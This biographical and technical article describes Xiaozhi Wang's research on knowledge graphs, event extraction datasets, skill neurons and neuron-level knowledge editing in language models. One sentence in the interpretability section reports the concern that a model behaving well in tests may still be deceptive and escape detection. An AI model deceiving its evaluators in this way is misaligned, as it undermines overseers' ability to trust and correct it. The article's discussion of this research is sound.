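# Xiaozhi Wang: research on knowledge, events and neurons in language models

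## Career and stated research aims

Xiaozhi Wang (王晓智) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in China who works on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Since August 2025 he has been an assistant professor and PhD supervisor at the Institute of Data and Information of Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School. His first papers were about automatically extracting facts and events from text. Since 2022 he has also searched inside language models for the neurons, or small units, that particular abilities depend on, and more recently for those that help keep a model's answers safe. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by looking at its internal parts.

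Other researchers share his romanised name. Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School (2025) published a faculty page on 27 August 2025 that lists twelve papers alongside his Chinese name and a link to his personal homepage, so those papers can be identified as his.

### Education and posts

Wang has spent almost his whole career at Tsinghua. He entered its Department of Computer Science and Technology in August 2016, and by early 2017 he was a research assistant in the Tsinghua Natural Language Processing Group. Juanzi Li and Zhiyuan Liu supervised him there, according to his intern profile at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Liu also advised his bachelor's degree, which he finished in June 2020. Before graduating, he published a 2018 paper on extracting relations between entities from text in several languages and two 2019 papers on events and the people and things that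 take part in them. From July to September 2019 he was at Mila with Jian Tang. Tang is also the last author of KEPLER, Wang's 2021 method for training one model on both text and a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts about how entities relate to each other.

He then did his doctorate in the same department, from August 2020 to June 2025, and lists Li as his adviser in his CV. His research is associated with Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, which hosts the code for his 2022 paper on skill neurons. Lei Hou, from the same department, is a senior co-author on much of this work, including the skill-neuron paper, where Hou is a corresponding author, but Wang does not list Hou as an adviser. From February to August 2024, Wang visited Heng Ji's laboratory at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

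In early 2025 he was a final-year student looking for a job, and within months of graduating he had the post in Shenzhen. He is now recruiting doctoral students, and Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School's catalogue of doctoral places for 2027, *2027年清华大学深圳国际研究生院招收内地博士研究生目录（推免）*, lists him as a supervisor in computer science and in an interdisciplinary data science programme taught in English.

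Wang received China's National Scholarship in 2024 and his department's award for excellent PhD graduates in 2025. He also shared a 2023 Outstanding Paper Award from EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. The winning paper is about testing how robust information extraction systems are. Ji Qi and Chuchun Zhang led it, and Wang was the third author. In both 2024 and 2025, he served as an area chair for EMNLP and its sister conference ACL, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions. The students he lists as collaborators on his homepage include Kaiyue Wen, now a PhD student at Stanford, and Jianhui Chen. Wen shared first authorship with him on the skill-neuron paper, and Chen did on the safety-neuron paper.

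### What he says he is trying to do

In his CV from his last years as a student, Wang describes his research interest as the interaction of knowledge and large language models, which he divides into three topics. The first is understanding the models, which means explaining their inner workings and, more ambitiously, discovering the principles of intelligent systems. The second is improving models with knowledge bases. The third is knowledge acquisition, or enabling models to understand and gather knowledge themselves.

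Of the sixteen publications he selected for the CV, ten fall under knowledge acquisition, four under understanding and two under knowledge-enhanced models. Eight of the ten on knowledge acquisition are about events, including the MAVEN dataset papers. Of the four on understanding, only the skill-neuron paper is about finding particular neurons. The other three are about whether models have knowledge of concepts, whether the trained prompts that adapt a model to one task transfer to another, and whether different tasks share an underlying space of such prompts.

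On his homepage in early 2025, Wang named two directions instead of three. One was getting models to seek out and understand complicated knowledge, such as events and their causes, and the other was finding out how models work inside and how this could "fundamentally help improve and steer language models". The news items from that February belong to the second direction. One announces a paper on editing a model's knowledge at the level of single neurons, and another announces OpenSAE, a toolkit for training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. Wang was therefore already working with these features, the main alternative to neurons as a unit of study, before he had his own group.

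Mechanistic interpretability is now the first research interest on his profile at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School. He aims to explain how models behave and to explore the scientific principles behind the emergence of artificial intelligence. His other main interest is using what he learns about the mechanisms to improve how people build, train and evaluate models. For example, he wants to explore sparsely activated architectures, in which only part of the network works on any given input, and to use a model's internal states to guide training data selection and evaluation. He hopes this will make models more knowledgeable, efficient, safe and autonomous. The profile then lists knowledge acquisition and knowledge-enhanced models as research he "has also conducted".

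This changes the emphasis more than the subject. The CV already listed understanding models first, and the 2027 doctoral catalogue still offers applicants natural language processing, knowledge engineering and large models, but not interpretability. Of the twelve selected papers on the faculty page, six are about events and one is about locating neurons. The safety-neuron paper is not included. The profile therefore better reflects what Wang intends his group to do than what he has mostly published.

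The profile lists safety as one of four things that a better understanding of models might improve. The CV, homepage and faculty page contain no statement by Wang on AI risk or AI governance.

### Neurons and activations

Most current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them in two steps. The attention step adds information from other tokens' vectors to each vector. The feed-forward step processes each vector separately and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into scores for possible words. RoBERTa, the model in Wang's skill-neuron experiments, was trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence, whereas Llama 2 and similar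 models used in chatbots are trained to predict the next token.

Wang's neurons are in the feed-forward step, which accounts for about two-thirds of the parameters in a layer (the numbers that training adjusts). The formula for it, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, is:

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the vector of one token, K and V are tables of weights with one row per neuron, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and f is a simple function that, in a common version, turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in its row of K, adds up the products and adds its offset from b₁. Then f converts the sum into a single number, the neuron's activation, and the neuron multiplies its row of V by that activation. The layer's output is the sum of the results from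 all its neurons, plus b₂.

As a simplified example with two-number vectors, consider a neuron with input weights (3, −1), no offset, and output weights (0.5, 2). For a token with the vector (1, 2), the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds (0.5, 2) to the output. For a token with the vector (1, 4), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, which the function turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing. The input weights determine which tokens activate the neuron, which then changes their vectors according to its output weights.

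Wang and colleagues define a neuron as a pair of weight rows, which stay fixed after training, while its activation changes with the token and the text. They chose this definition because they wanted to know how skills are distributed among a model's parameters. They note that some researchers use "neuron" for the activation, and others for one position in the vector that passes between layers. Two papers on "neurons" may therefore be about different objects, and their results are not always relevant to each other.

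Newer models have a slightly different feed-forward step. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, in which each neuron has two rows of input weights. The model computes a sum from each row, passes one sum through the function f, and multiplies the result by the other sum to get the activation. Each neuron still has a single activation and a single row of output weights, so the basic description still applies. Based on the percentages Chen and colleagues give, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has roughly 350,000 neurons and that of Gemma has nearly 700,000.

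### Mechanistic interpretability

People who train a neural network decide how it learns but not what it learns. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, instead of only observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that relates a model's behaviour to its internal mechanisms.

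Chen and colleagues describe the two stages that studies of this kind usually have. Researchers first locate components that seem to matter for some behaviour, such as neurons whose activations track the right answer to a task. This establishes only a correlation, since a neuron can carry information that the rest of the model never uses. The researchers then intervene, most commonly by activation patching. They run the model on a normal prompt and save the activations of the chosen components. Next they run it on a corrupted prompt, which makes it lose the right answer, and replace the new activations with the saved ones. If the right answer becomes likely again, those components help produce it, and the size of the recovery measures how much they matter.

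According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the units of earlier language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Others trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information from a layer's activations, and in 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of such probes to identify individual neurons automatically. Meanwhile, computer vision researchers developed the idea of circuits, in which interpretable features combine into understandable algorithms. These communities worked largely separately before they came together under the field's present name. Wang came to the subject from language processing, and his method of scoring neurons by how well they predict a label has much in common with the probing work.

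Wang hopes such findings can make models better or safer, but how far they can do so is an open question. Barez and colleagues see a need for internal evidence because a model that behaves well in tests may still be deceptive, but they doubt whether current mechanistic methods can catch such failures. The methods still rely heavily on human judgement. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field "remains largely a qualitative science", with few compact mathematical principles.

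The same paper lists locality among the field's core assumptions, meaning that researchers can trace a feature or mechanism to a particular subset of a model's components. Wang's neuron papers depend on a strong form of this assumption, in which the components are single neurons and a fairly small share of them produces most of the behavior being studied. A long-standing rival view, discussed by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986, is that a network can spread its representation of one concept across many units, each of which may also help represent other concepts. Where that holds, a neuron that predicts the right answer may be only part of the mechanism, and changing it may disturb abilities unrelated to the task.

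## Knowledge graphs and events

Before Wang studied the abilities inside language models, he tried to supply knowledge they lacked. The models of the late 2010s handled grammar and general language tasks well but were unreliable on facts. In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) attributed this to the training text, where facts are sparse and appear in complicated forms, so a model that learns only by predicting words picks up few of them. The approach in his early papers follows from that diagnosis. It is to supply models with knowledge from structured stores, fill those stores by extracting facts and events from text, and measure carefully whether each step works.

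### KEPLER: one model for text and a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Conventional methods give every entity its own trained vector, so an entity absent from training has no vector. KEPLER, whose final version appeared in 2021, instead computes an entity's vector from a written description of it.

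The network that does this is RoBERTa. It reads the opening section of an entity's Wikipedia article, and its output at a marker in front of the text becomes the entity's vector. Each relation has a separate trained vector. For a triple with head h, relation r and tail t, KEPLER then measures how far h + r lies from t, adding up the absolute differences:

d_r(h, t) = ‖h + r − t‖₁

A small distance means that the triple fits. Training should make the distance small for true triples and large for false ones, which the program makes by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity. The first loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

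L_KE = −log σ(γ − d_r(h, t)) − (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(d_r(h′ᵢ, t′ᵢ) − γ)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, γ is a threshold distance, and the sum runs over n false triples. With γ at 4, a true triple at distance 1 adds about 0.05 to the loss and one at distance 6 adds about 2.1, so training reduces the second distance.

The second loss continues RoBERTa's ordinary training. The program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, hides most of them, and penalises the model when it gives the original tokens a low probability:

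L_MLM = −Σ log p(xⱼ | altered text), summed over the chosen positions j

The total is simply L = L_KE + L_MLM. Both parts matter. On TACRED, a test of naming the relation between two entities in a sentence, KEPLER reached an F1 score of 72.0, but a version with only the graph loss fell to 62.0. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and 100 is perfect.)

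KEPLER needed a large graph with a description for every entity. No existing dataset had both, so Wang and colleagues built Wikidata5M from the July 2019 copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia. It has 4,594,485 entities, 822 relations and about 20.6 million triples. One version of its test set contains only entities that never occur in training, like new entries added to a graph.

KEPLER's gains over RoBERTa, its base model, were modest. On TACRED, RoBERTa scored 70.7, and a RoBERTa with extra training on the same text as KEPLER scored 70.2. KEPLER stayed close to RoBERTa on general language tests, so the added knowledge did little harm. It did best at completing triples with unseen entities, a task that required ranking all candidates. It put the right entity in its top ten 71.9% of the time, against 54.6% for an older method that also reads descriptions and 19.6% for plain RoBERTa.

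On entities that were in the training graph, KEPLER scored 24.4%, while TransE, a simple 2013 method that stores one vector per entity, scored 39.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the computation a large network needs, which limited KEPLER to one false triple per true one and 30 passes through the data. TransE used 64 false triples per true one and 1,000 passes. KEPLER also hardly improved direct recall of facts. On one large set of fill-in-the-blank questions, it got 24.6% right and the original RoBERTa got 24.7%. This is a weak result for a method meant to put facts into a model, although Wang and colleagues doubt that such questions measure knowledge well.

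### Extracting events from text

A triple is better suited to lasting facts than to events. Event extraction turns a report of an event into structured data. In the invented sentence "The rebels attacked the garrison at Velmar on Tuesday, and 300 residents fled to the coast," the word "attacked" is a trigger, the word that most clearly expresses an event. The event's type is Attack. Its arguments are the participants and circumstances, each with a role: the rebels are the Agent, the garrison is the Patient and Velmar is the Location. The word "fled" triggers a second event, with the residents as its Agent. The two events are also linked, since the attack came first and the residents would not have fled without it.

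Wang's group annotated these layers on the same 4,480 English Wikipedia articles. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) marked triggers and types, *MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added the links between events, and *MAVEN-Arg* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) added the arguments. The scores below are the best each paper reports for a model trained on its data.

| Dataset | What it marks | Size | Best F1 |
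|---|---|---|---|
| MAVEN | Triggers and types | 118,732 event mentions, 168 types | 67.8 |
| MAVEN-ERE | Mentions of the same event | 103,193 distinct events | 82.1 |
| | Order in time | 1,216,217 links | 56.0 |
| | Causes and preconditions | 57,992 links | 31.5 |
| | Events that are part of others | 15,841 links | 27.5 |
| MAVEN-Arg | Arguments and their roles | 290,613 arguments, 612 roles | 35.6 |

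Before MAVEN, the usual dataset was ACE 2005, whose 5,349 event mentions and 33 event types were too few to compare modern models reliably. On ACE 2005, an older recurrent network beat a BERT-based model by 76.8 to 74.3. On MAVEN, the BERT-based model won by 67.1 to 62.8, and scores varied less between training runs.

Annotators cannot easily keep 168 event types in mind, so software first proposed possible triggers and fifteen likely types for each. Then 121 crowd workers labelled the articles, two to an article, and 17 experienced annotators settled the final labels. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, agreement on triggers was only 38.2% among the crowd workers and 64.1% among the experienced annotators. So some of the models' errors are probably cases where careful people would also disagree. The collection is also less general than its 168 types suggest, since almost a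 third of the articles are about military conflicts.

Links are harder to annotate because their number grows with the number of pairs of events. An article has about 25 event mentions on average, which makes about 300 pairs. For MAVEN-ERE, annotators placed the start and end of each event on a timeline instead of labelling each pair, and software worked out the order of every pair. The dataset has over a million of these temporal links, but the annotators made fewer judgements than that, since 88.8% of the links follow logically from others.

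Annotators then looked for causal links between events where one preceded the other or the two overlapped. They labelled a link "cause" if the first event made the second inevitable, and "precondition" if the second would not have happened without the first. About four-fifths of the causal links in the dataset are preconditions, as is the link between the attack on Velmar and the flight. RoBERTa was good at identifying repeated mentions of an event but poor at identifying causal links, even after training on all four kinds of link together.

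MAVEN-Arg took the most preparation. One author and two linguists spent three years writing the roles and their definitions, and 202 annotators applied them. The annotators could mark any stretch of text in the article as an argument, not only the names of people or places. This makes the task more realistic and the scoring stricter. In a sample of the best model's errors, 52% were arguments it had missed and 35% were arguments it had found but marked with the wrong start or end.

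### Why published scores did not compare

In *The Devil is in the Details*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 116 papers on event extraction, a task on which papers were reporting steady progress, and re-ran eight models. They found that many of the reported scores measured different things.

The first difference was in how researchers prepared the data. The ACE 2005 dataset yields 6,040 arguments with one common script and 9,683 with another, because the first script leaves out times, values and pronouns. Yet 63% of the papers did not identify a shared script. When Peng and colleagues changed only the script, the F1 score of PAIE, an argument extraction model, fell by 15.2 points.

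Scoring rules differed too. Some models label a fixed list of candidate phrases, while others can mark any words in the text. If the right answer is "Chief Executive" and a model marks "as Chief Executive of", one scoring program may count one error, while another may count several or give credit. Scoring the models by the same rule changed argument scores by 1.2 to 2.6 points, raising some and lowering others.

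The largest distortion came from testing argument extraction alone. About 95% of the papers that covered only arguments gave their models the correct triggers, which no real system has. One BERT-based model scored 67.2 with correct triggers and 47.2 with triggers predicted by another program.

These choices could reverse a ranking. CLEVE, a 2021 model that Wang co-developed, has extra training aimed at events. In the original papers, it scored 61.1 on arguments and PAIE scored 72.7. Under a shared set of rules, CLEVE scored 61.0 and PAIE 52.7, because PAIE's original score relied on correct triggers. The comparison favours the group's own model, but Peng and colleagues published their rules and code as OmniEvent, a toolkit that prepares the common datasets, standardises the outputs and supplies predicted triggers.

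### Asking what models already know

From 2022 Wang also worked on tests of the knowledge that models acquire without a graph. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, asked whether models understand concepts, such as what kind of thing an entity is and what is true of that kind. The test has three tasks:

- Given an entity, pick the one of 21 others that belongs to the same concept. For the football club Inter Milan the right choice is another club, and the city of Milan is a trap.
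- Judge whether a statement such as "mammals raise their young on milk" is true of a concept.
- Choose how specific a concept the context supports. If Dolly is running on the grassland, the sentence shows that Dolly is an animal but not that she is a mammal.

After training on each task, the best of the six main models scored 27.9%, 72.5% and 54.2%, while people scored 79.5%, 91.4% and 85.6%. The second score overstates the models' ability, because guessing would get about half of such statements right. When models had to judge a property correctly at every level of a chain such as horse, mammal, animal, none got more than about 24% of the chains right, compared with 91.2% for people. BERT accepted false statements more often when their words tended to occur together in Wikipedia, which suggests that it relied on association. Larger models did somewhat better, but one with 11 billion parameters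 still scored well below people.

In *KoLA*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models' knowledge of the world. The 19 tasks covered four levels: remembering facts, understanding them in text, reasoning with them, and creating plausible new content. They reused Wikidata5M, MAVEN, MAVEN-ERE and COPEN. Since a model may have seen any published test during training, the team also planned to collect at least 500 new articles every three months and write new questions about them.

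For the creative level, a model continues a story twice, once freely and once with a list of the events that actually followed. If the two continuations are similar, the model generated plausible events without the list. This similarity had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings of faithfulness.

GPT-4 came first overall on KoLA in September 2023. Among models without training to follow instructions, larger ones tended to remember more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Among models with such training, that correlation was only 0.34, but the correlation between size and reasoning was 0.53, compared with 0.02 in the untrained group. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may show an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. The evidence is thin because the two groups contain different models, which differ in much besides this training.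 KoLA also scores each model relative to the others in the same round, so its 2023 scores cannot be used as a fixed standard for later models.

Models also go out of date. Knowledge editing updates a model's knowledge without retraining it from scratch, and researchers had usually done it one triple at a time. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that the event is the natural unit. If a football captain moves to a club abroad, the player's club and league change, the old club's captain becomes unknown, and the new club may sell more tickets. Their benchmark, ELKEN, has 1,515 such events, with 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about likely trends. A good edit changes the answers that the event affects and no others.

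After further training on the new events, the 2021 model GPT-J answered only 2.3% of the affected factual questions correctly. With the right event in its prompt, it answered 49.9% correctly, but it got every question about an event right for only 17.1% of events. It also gave the same answer as before to only 29.1% of the unrelated questions. TULU 2, a newer model, got every factual question right for 30.5% of events. Peng and colleagues did not test methods that locate and rewrite particular weights, because those methods work on triples.

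*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses ELKEN's factual questions but drops those about trends, because a trend depends on more than the event in question. This criticism is fair, since a club can sign a star and still sell fewer tickets.

### Whether larger models made this work unnecessary

One objection to the early papers is that if a large general model learns more facts as it grows and can extract events when prompted, there is less need to train it on a knowledge graph or build a separate event extractor.

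KEPLER's own results partly support the objection. Adding the graph raised RoBERTa's score on TACRED by 1.3 points, whereas moving from BERT to RoBERTa, with more text and better training but no graph, had raised the score by 4.7. Extraction results also give the objection some support. GPT-4 scored 25.1 on a sample of 50 MAVEN-Arg articles after seeing only two annotated examples. Four of the six specialised models, trained on thousands of articles, scored between 12.7 and 22.1 on the full test set.

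The best specialised model scored 35.6, while GPT-4 scored 26.6 even with the definition of every role in its prompt. However, Wang and colleagues made little effort to optimise GPT-4's performance, and the scoring penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. A nine-point lead over a 2023 model is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The annotations may stay useful longer than the specialised models, because people still have to define what counts as an event or an argument before they can check a general model's output.

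The case for outside knowledge is stronger when the facts are new. In the ELKEN experiments, TULU 2 answered 4.7% of the affected factual questions correctly after further training on the events, and 59.3% when a search program found the relevant event and put it in the prompt. The search program supplied the event as a sentence of plain text, so models may still need outside knowledge without needing it as triples or built into their weights, as KEPLER tried to do.

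## Skill neurons: are task abilities held in identifiable neurons?

Wang's research on neurons grew out of work on prompt tuning, an efficient way to adapt a language model to a task. Researchers add vectors called soft prompts to the model's input and train them while keeping the model's own weights fixed. In a 2022 NAACL paper, Yusheng Su, Wang and colleagues examined whether soft prompts trained for one task also work for another. They found that prompts tend to transfer better when they activate the same neurons, and suggested that soft prompts work by bringing out abilities the model already has. Wang also co-wrote a study of whether many tasks share one underlying space of prompts.

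Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that some individual neurons, which they called skill neurons, predict the right answer to a task almost as well as the whole model does.

### How to score a neuron

Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a model with 110 million parameters. They put 127 soft prompts in front of each input, along with a blank for the model to fill. For film reviews, they trained the prompts until the model tended to fill the blank correctly with "Positive" or "Negative". Attention carries information from the review to the prompt positions, so a neuron's activation there depends on the review. The researchers could therefore examine activations at the same prompt positions for every text, whatever its length or wording.

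For a task with two labels, they scored every neuron as follows:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one prompt position over the training examples. This is its baseline.
2. For each example in a separate validation set, read an activation above the baseline as "positive" and any other as "negative".
3. Calculate Acc, the share of examples that get the right label this way.
4. Take the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc, because a neuron that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right.
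5. Do the same at the other prompt positions and keep the best score.
6. Repeat everything with four more sets of prompts, trained from different random starts, and average the five best scores.

As a formula, the score of a neuron N is:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σᵢ maxₚ max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Here i runs over the five sets of prompts and p over the positions in each set.

Suppose the validation set has five positive and five negative reviews, and a neuron's baseline at some position is 0.3. Its activation is above 0.3 for all five negative reviews and one positive review. Treating activations above the baseline as positive labels only one review correctly, so Acc is 0.1. The reverse rule labels nine correctly, so the neuron scores 0.9 at this position. If no other position gives a higher score, and the other four sets of prompts give 0.88, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.89, the final score is 0.89.

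The highest-scoring neurons are the skill neurons. The researchers split tasks with three labels into two yes-or-no questions and found the best neurons for each question.

This procedure slightly inflates the scores of useless neurons, because the score cannot fall below 0.5 and choosing the best of 127 positions raises it further. An untrained network scored in the same way is therefore a fairer baseline than 50%.

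### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tried seven tasks. Three involve classifying sentiment (SST-2, IMDB and TweetEval). In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. AG News and DBpedia involve classifying topics, which the researchers reduced to two per dataset, such as business and sport. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Top neurons" means the best single neuron or, for TweetEval and MNLI, a simple classifier that uses only the best neuron for each of the two questions.

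| Task | Whole model, trained prompts | Top neurons, trained prompts | Top neurons, random prompts | Top neurons, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

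On six of the seven tasks, one or two neurons came within about two points of the whole model. On TweetEval they scored 56.0 against the model's 70.0, though Wang and colleagues describe the results as comparable on all seven. The untrained network scored 48.3 on TweetEval in all five trials, as a classifier would if it always gave the same answer, and the top neurons beat that by less than eight points. TweetEval's three labels do not explain the gap, since MNLI also has three.

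A high score shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested whether the model depends on these neurons by adding random noise to their activations, starting with the highest-scoring ones. On every task, accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. The model therefore relies on the skill neurons as a group. But the test cannot distinguish neurons that help produce an answer from those that only pass it on, because noise in either kind would reduce accuracy.

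Similar tasks also had similar rankings of neurons, especially in the upper layers. Accuracy on tweets fell more when the researchers disturbed neurons chosen for film reviews than when they disturbed those chosen for inference or topics. This suggests that the film-review neurons are involved in sentiment, not just general language processing.

Skill neurons could still detect particular words. Wang and colleagues listed the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron and concluded that these words do not convey sentiment. This conclusion is doubtful, because the least associated words include "sham", "bogus", "repression" and "abusers". More convincingly, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words, trained new prompts, and found that the neuron rankings stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.87. So the neurons do not depend on which words the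 model has to produce.

The researchers think the neurons arise in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Even with random prompts, which were not trained on the task, the top neurons scored far higher than those of an untrained network on film reviews and topics. The evidence is weaker for MNLI, and there was no difference on TweetEval. The same neurons also mattered when the team adapted RoBERTa by training small added layers or by changing only its bias terms, two methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged.

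Wang and colleagues used skill neurons to prune RoBERTa. In the top nine of its twelve layers, they kept the best 2% of neurons active for each task and fixed the rest at their baselines. This cut the model to 66.6% of its original parameters and made it about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on one processor. After they trained new prompts, the smaller model lost 6.8 points on MNLI, 4.7 on QNLI and 4.0 on IMDB, but only 1.0 on TweetEval. They did not compare this with keeping a random 2%, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons helped. Skill neurons also improved the earlier work on prompt transfer, where counting only the top 20% of them raised the correlation between shared neurons and successful transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

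The results depend on how one scores neurons. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that neurons with a strong preference for one class matter no more than others. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they applied that team's "selectivity index" to RoBERTa, but with their own score they found neurons that did matter.

### Skills without labels

The 2022 experiments covered one model and only English classification tasks. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (November 2025), by joint first authors Yixiu Zhao and Wang and their colleagues, extended the method to tasks without fixed labels. They correlate a neuron's activation on a soft prompt with any number that describes an example, such as the model's own error on it, instead of checking the neuron against a label. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, which processes text from left to right,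 so they put the soft prompts after the question.

They found neurons whose activation differed between questions about spatial reasoning and questions about metaphor. They also found neurons whose activation correlated with word overlap, on a test designed to catch models that rely on it when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations were moderate. The tenth-strongest, about 0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in word overlap.

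The arithmetic experiment was more surprising because it used no labels for skills. The researchers looked for neurons that tracked the model's error on multiple-choice questions, then read the ten questions on which the chosen neuron was least active. All ten were multiplications that one could answer from the last digit alone. For example, 47 × 36 must end in 2, so if only one option ends in 2, it must be correct. Across the dataset, the neuron's activation also differed clearly between questions with and without this shortcut.

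Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

### Evidence in favour of neurons

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed neurons' activations directly and found that the model's outputs changed roughly in proportion. They used the size of this effect to identify skill neurons.

The most detailed comparison with sparse autoencoders also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and fixed all but the top ones at their average activations. Leaving about 200 neurons unfixed preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right form. When they fixed those neurons instead, the preference almost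 disappeared. Getting the same result with sparse autoencoders took roughly as many features.

Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the output of the feed-forward layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, as Wang does. This change alone made the set of units they needed about 100 times smaller.

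They also examined a two-step question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They chose 23 neurons by hand from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This tests one neuron's role more directly than the noise experiments on RoBERTa did. Still, Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete set of neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily.

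Barez and colleagues give a theoretical reason why neurons might be meaningful units. The function f in the feed-forward step acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary combinations of them. Neurons are also simpler to study because they are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs extra training and reproduces the model's activations only approximately.

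Wang has also used neurons to edit facts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced FiNE in *Precise Localization of Memories*. For each token of the model's current answer, the method multiplies every neuron's activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights favour that token. It then adjusts the output weights of the neurons with the largest products until the new answer becomes likely.

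On GPT-J, FiNE and two established methods that edit whole layers, ROME and MEMIT, all made over 99% of the requested changes. On one test of facts that should stay the same, FiNE preserved 84.2% of the answers, MEMIT 53.2% and ROME 37.4%. However, FiNE made the model's text more repetitive, and a fluency score fell from 612 to 546, compared with 600 for ROME. FiNE's edits carried over unevenly to related questions. When a question used another name for the subject, the model's score rose from 21.7% before editing to 90.6%. On questions that required reasoning from the new fact, it rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. On questions about other logical consequences, it rose only from 14.8% to 17.5%.

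### Evidence against neurons

The main objection is that one neuron can be "polysemantic", serving several unrelated concepts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, suppose feature A activates one neuron, feature B activates a second, and feature C activates both. The first neuron alone cannot distinguish A from C, and someone who studies only that neuron will miss the second neuron's role in C. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover A, B and C as separate units.

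Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them for all its features. Whatever the cause, if a sentiment neuron has other functions, Wang's seven tasks could not show what they are, for instance when the model reads computer code. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu similarly say that "cultural neurons" mix knowledge of a culture with the words that usually go with it.

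It is also hard to define what counts as a skill. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, regard neurons as a natural unit of study, but argue that most tasks need many abilities that are hard to separate. They also distinguish neurons that help with a task from those that hinder it, which Wang's score does not do because it is high for any neuron that predicts the label well, whatever the neuron's effect on the answer.

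Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that abilities can be located in neurons but single facts cannot. They worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways and applied an established method for finding the neurons that store a fact. Two wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3% of their neurons on average. Doubling the activations of the identified neurons made the right answer more likely in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the activations of the identified neurons to zero made the right answer less likely in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons.

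These results cast doubt on FiNE's assumption that particular neurons store a fact. Huang and colleagues did not test FiNE itself, but they found that editing layers other than the one ROME selects works about as well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. FiNE may be a good way to change an answer even if its assumption is wrong.

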